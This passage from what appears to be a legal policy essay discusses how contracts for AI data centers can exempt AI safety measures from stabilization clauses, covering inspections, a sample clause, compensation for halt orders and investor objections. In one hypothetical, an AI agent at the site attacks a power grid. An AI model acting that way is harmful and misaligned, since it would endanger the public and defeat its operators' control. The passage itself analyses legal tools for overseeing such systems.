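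Some contracts schedule a review instead of an end date. Under the Azerbaijani agreement, either side can raise new commercial issues other than taxes before each ten-year extension. If they cannot agree, arbitrators decide, taking into account changed circumstances, the benefits and burdens on each side, and the project's commercial viability. This is stronger than a duty to negotiate, because a company cannot defeat the review by refusing every proposal. But the first review comes only after 40 years. For AI, a review every three years would be more useful, and the contract would need to specify what happens if the talks fail, because the company has no reason to compromise if the old protection continues.

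### Cooperation with inspectors

The clauses described so far limit what the company can claim. A duty to cooperate requires the company to admit inspectors, keep records of large computing jobs, and install equipment that can measure power use or stop a workload. Because the duty is in the contract from the start, requiring the company to comply is not a change in law, and the state owes nothing extra for the inspections the contract describes.

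However, the host has to know at signing roughly what its inspectors will need, and the duty binds only the company that signs. If that company is the landlord, the contract should require it to include the same duty in every lease.

Enforcement is the other difficulty. Amnesty pointed out that Turkey's main way to enforce the pipeline companies' commitment to EU standards was arbitration in Geneva, which would be slow and expensive. An inspector refused entry to a site cannot wait two years for a tribunal. Illinois's approach is more practical, because a company that breaks the law can lose its tax exemption. It is also better to set inspectors' powers by statute and have the company accept them in the contract, so that a local court can enforce them immediately.

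### A sample clause

The following clause combines several of these devices. It would go into a host-government agreement that otherwise contains a full stabilization clause.

> 1. The State may adopt and enforce AI safety measures at any time. They apply to the Project despite any other term of this Agreement. Except under paragraphs 3 and 4, the State owes no compensation for them.
> 2. An AI safety measure is a law, rule or order made in good faith, mainly to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It may require anyone to test, monitor, report on, secure, open to inspection or halt those systems or the computing that runs them, or impose a similar duty. It includes a charge that covers only the cost of supervising these duties.
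> 3. The State shall compensate the Company for the added cost of a measure that treats the Company or its tenants worse than others in a comparable position, unless a difference in risk justifies it. The State must prove that justification. A measure that follows a published international standard is presumed justified.
> 4. An order to halt computing takes effect immediately. An independent reviewer with access to secret evidence shall examine the order within 14 days and at least every 14 days after that. The State shall compensate the Company for any period in which, on the evidence then available, the order was unjustified.
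> 5. The Company shall include paragraphs 1 and 2 in every lease for the Project.

A real clause would need more detail, such as how to appoint the reviewer, and lawyers would have to adapt it to the country's law.

#### A general reporting law

If the host required every large AI developer and data center to report serious incidents within 72 hours, the law would apply to the data center without compensation, because reporting is one of the duties in paragraph 2 and the law treats everyone alike. At the assumed cost of $5 million a year, the state would avoid paying the $47 million it would owe under a full economic-equilibrium clause.

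If the law also requires companies to search their own systems for break-ins, the word "monitor" covers that requirement. A charge to fund the staff who read the reports is covered too, if it does not exceed the cost of supervision. A charge that also paid for roads would be an ordinary tax, and the main stabilization clause would apply.

#### A testing rule that affects one foreign operator

Suppose the host government requires safety tests at every site above 400 megawatts, and the only data center that large is owned by a foreign company.

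Even though the rule affects only this company, it would probably get no compensation if no other site in the country does comparable work, because it would have nobody to compare itself with. But if a domestic company trains equally powerful models at a 390-megawatt site, it looks as if officials chose the threshold to spare that company, and the state would have to show that the larger site is riskier. If the state cannot show this, it owes the foreign company compensation, but the tests continue. Its cheapest remedy is to lower the threshold so that both companies have to test, which also improves safety.

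The result depends on how the contract defines discrimination. The two OECD contracts in Shemberg's study that defined it required both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory effect. Under that definition, the foreign company would need evidence of what officials intended, such as emails or minutes. Under the sample clause, the test is the effect, and the state has to explain it. This leaves the host less freedom, but it should already have its reasons for the threshold on file.

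The presumption in paragraph 3 would help a state that copied its threshold from an international standard. The company could still try to show that officials chose that standard because it left out the domestic site.

#### An emergency halt order

Finally, suppose a regulator learns that an AI agent at the site is attacking a power grid and orders the operator to stop all computing. Under the pipeline agreement, the order would be lawful if the threat was imminent and material, but the operator could ignore it, at some legal risk, while disputing whether the threat met that test. Under the sample clause, the operator would have to obey the order before disputing it.

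Under such a clause, a state that halts a data center for 60 days owes nothing if the danger lasted that long. But if the reviewer finds that the evidence no longer supported the order after day 20, the state owes compensation for the other 40 days. For a data center with $6 billion in annual revenue, that could be about $658 million.

This gives the regulator a strong reason to lift the order promptly, but it could also frighten the regulator into lifting it too soon, which would repeat regulatory chill. The host can reduce that risk by limiting what it pays. A Latin American transport contract compensated the company only enough to meet its senior debt payments. If the data center owed its lenders $1.5 billion a year, the host would pay about $164 million for 40 days on that basis, which would protect the lenders and leave the company to bear its lost profit.

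The clause leaves two problems unsolved. First, if the order cuts power to a whole building, the owner may breach its promise to tenants to keep the power on. Paragraph 5 would help by putting the regulator's powers in each lease, but the leases should also excuse outages that the regulator orders. Second, a foreign investor could still bring a claim under an investment treaty, because the contract cannot amend a treaty. The clause would not bind a tribunal, but it would be good evidence that the investor had no reason to expect the law on AI safety to stay the same. The *Parkerings* tribunal's reasoning supports that view.

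### Whether the exception empties the promise

Investors will object that such a wide exception leaves little of the promise of stability. The danger is greater for an AI data center than for a pipeline because nearly everything done in the building involves AI systems. A government could present an electricity limit as a safety measure on the grounds that it slows training, or require customers' data to stay in the country on the grounds that this makes inspections easier. A lender that reads paragraph 2 may conclude that the state can change any rule by calling the change a safety measure.

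The wording already limits this somewhat, because a rule's main purpose has to be preventing serious harm, and a tribunal can check that against how the government behaves. An electricity limit adopted during a drought would fail the test, so the stabilization clause would still apply. The investor also keeps full protection on taxes, land, power and permits.

Non-discrimination is the strongest protection where several companies do similar work, because a government is less likely to invent a costly safety rule if its own companies have to follow it. A country with only one large data center may have no other company to compare it with, as the 400-megawatt case showed. The contract could then let the company compare itself with similar sites abroad, though this risks long arguments over which countries are similar.

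International standards help in such cases because a company can hardly claim that a rule is a pretext for extracting better terms if it follows a standard that other countries also use. But few detailed standards for AI safety exist, and a small host may need a rule before a relevant standard exists. The sample clause therefore uses standards only to make the state's case easier to prove. If a host accepted them as a limit, as Turkey had to under the pipeline undertaking, it could not respond to a new danger without paying until an international body had agreed on what to do.

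Independent review of halt orders can be quick. In Britain, a judicial commissioner must review an urgent surveillance warrant within three working days of its issue and can see the secret material behind it. A host government could have a similar official review halt orders.

The reviewer would need technical advisers, since a judge alone could not tell whether an AI agent was still dangerous. The investor will also want a say in who appoints the reviewer, because an official whom the government can dismiss would give the investor little protection. Both sides could agree on a short list of candidates when they sign the contract and update the list at each contract review.
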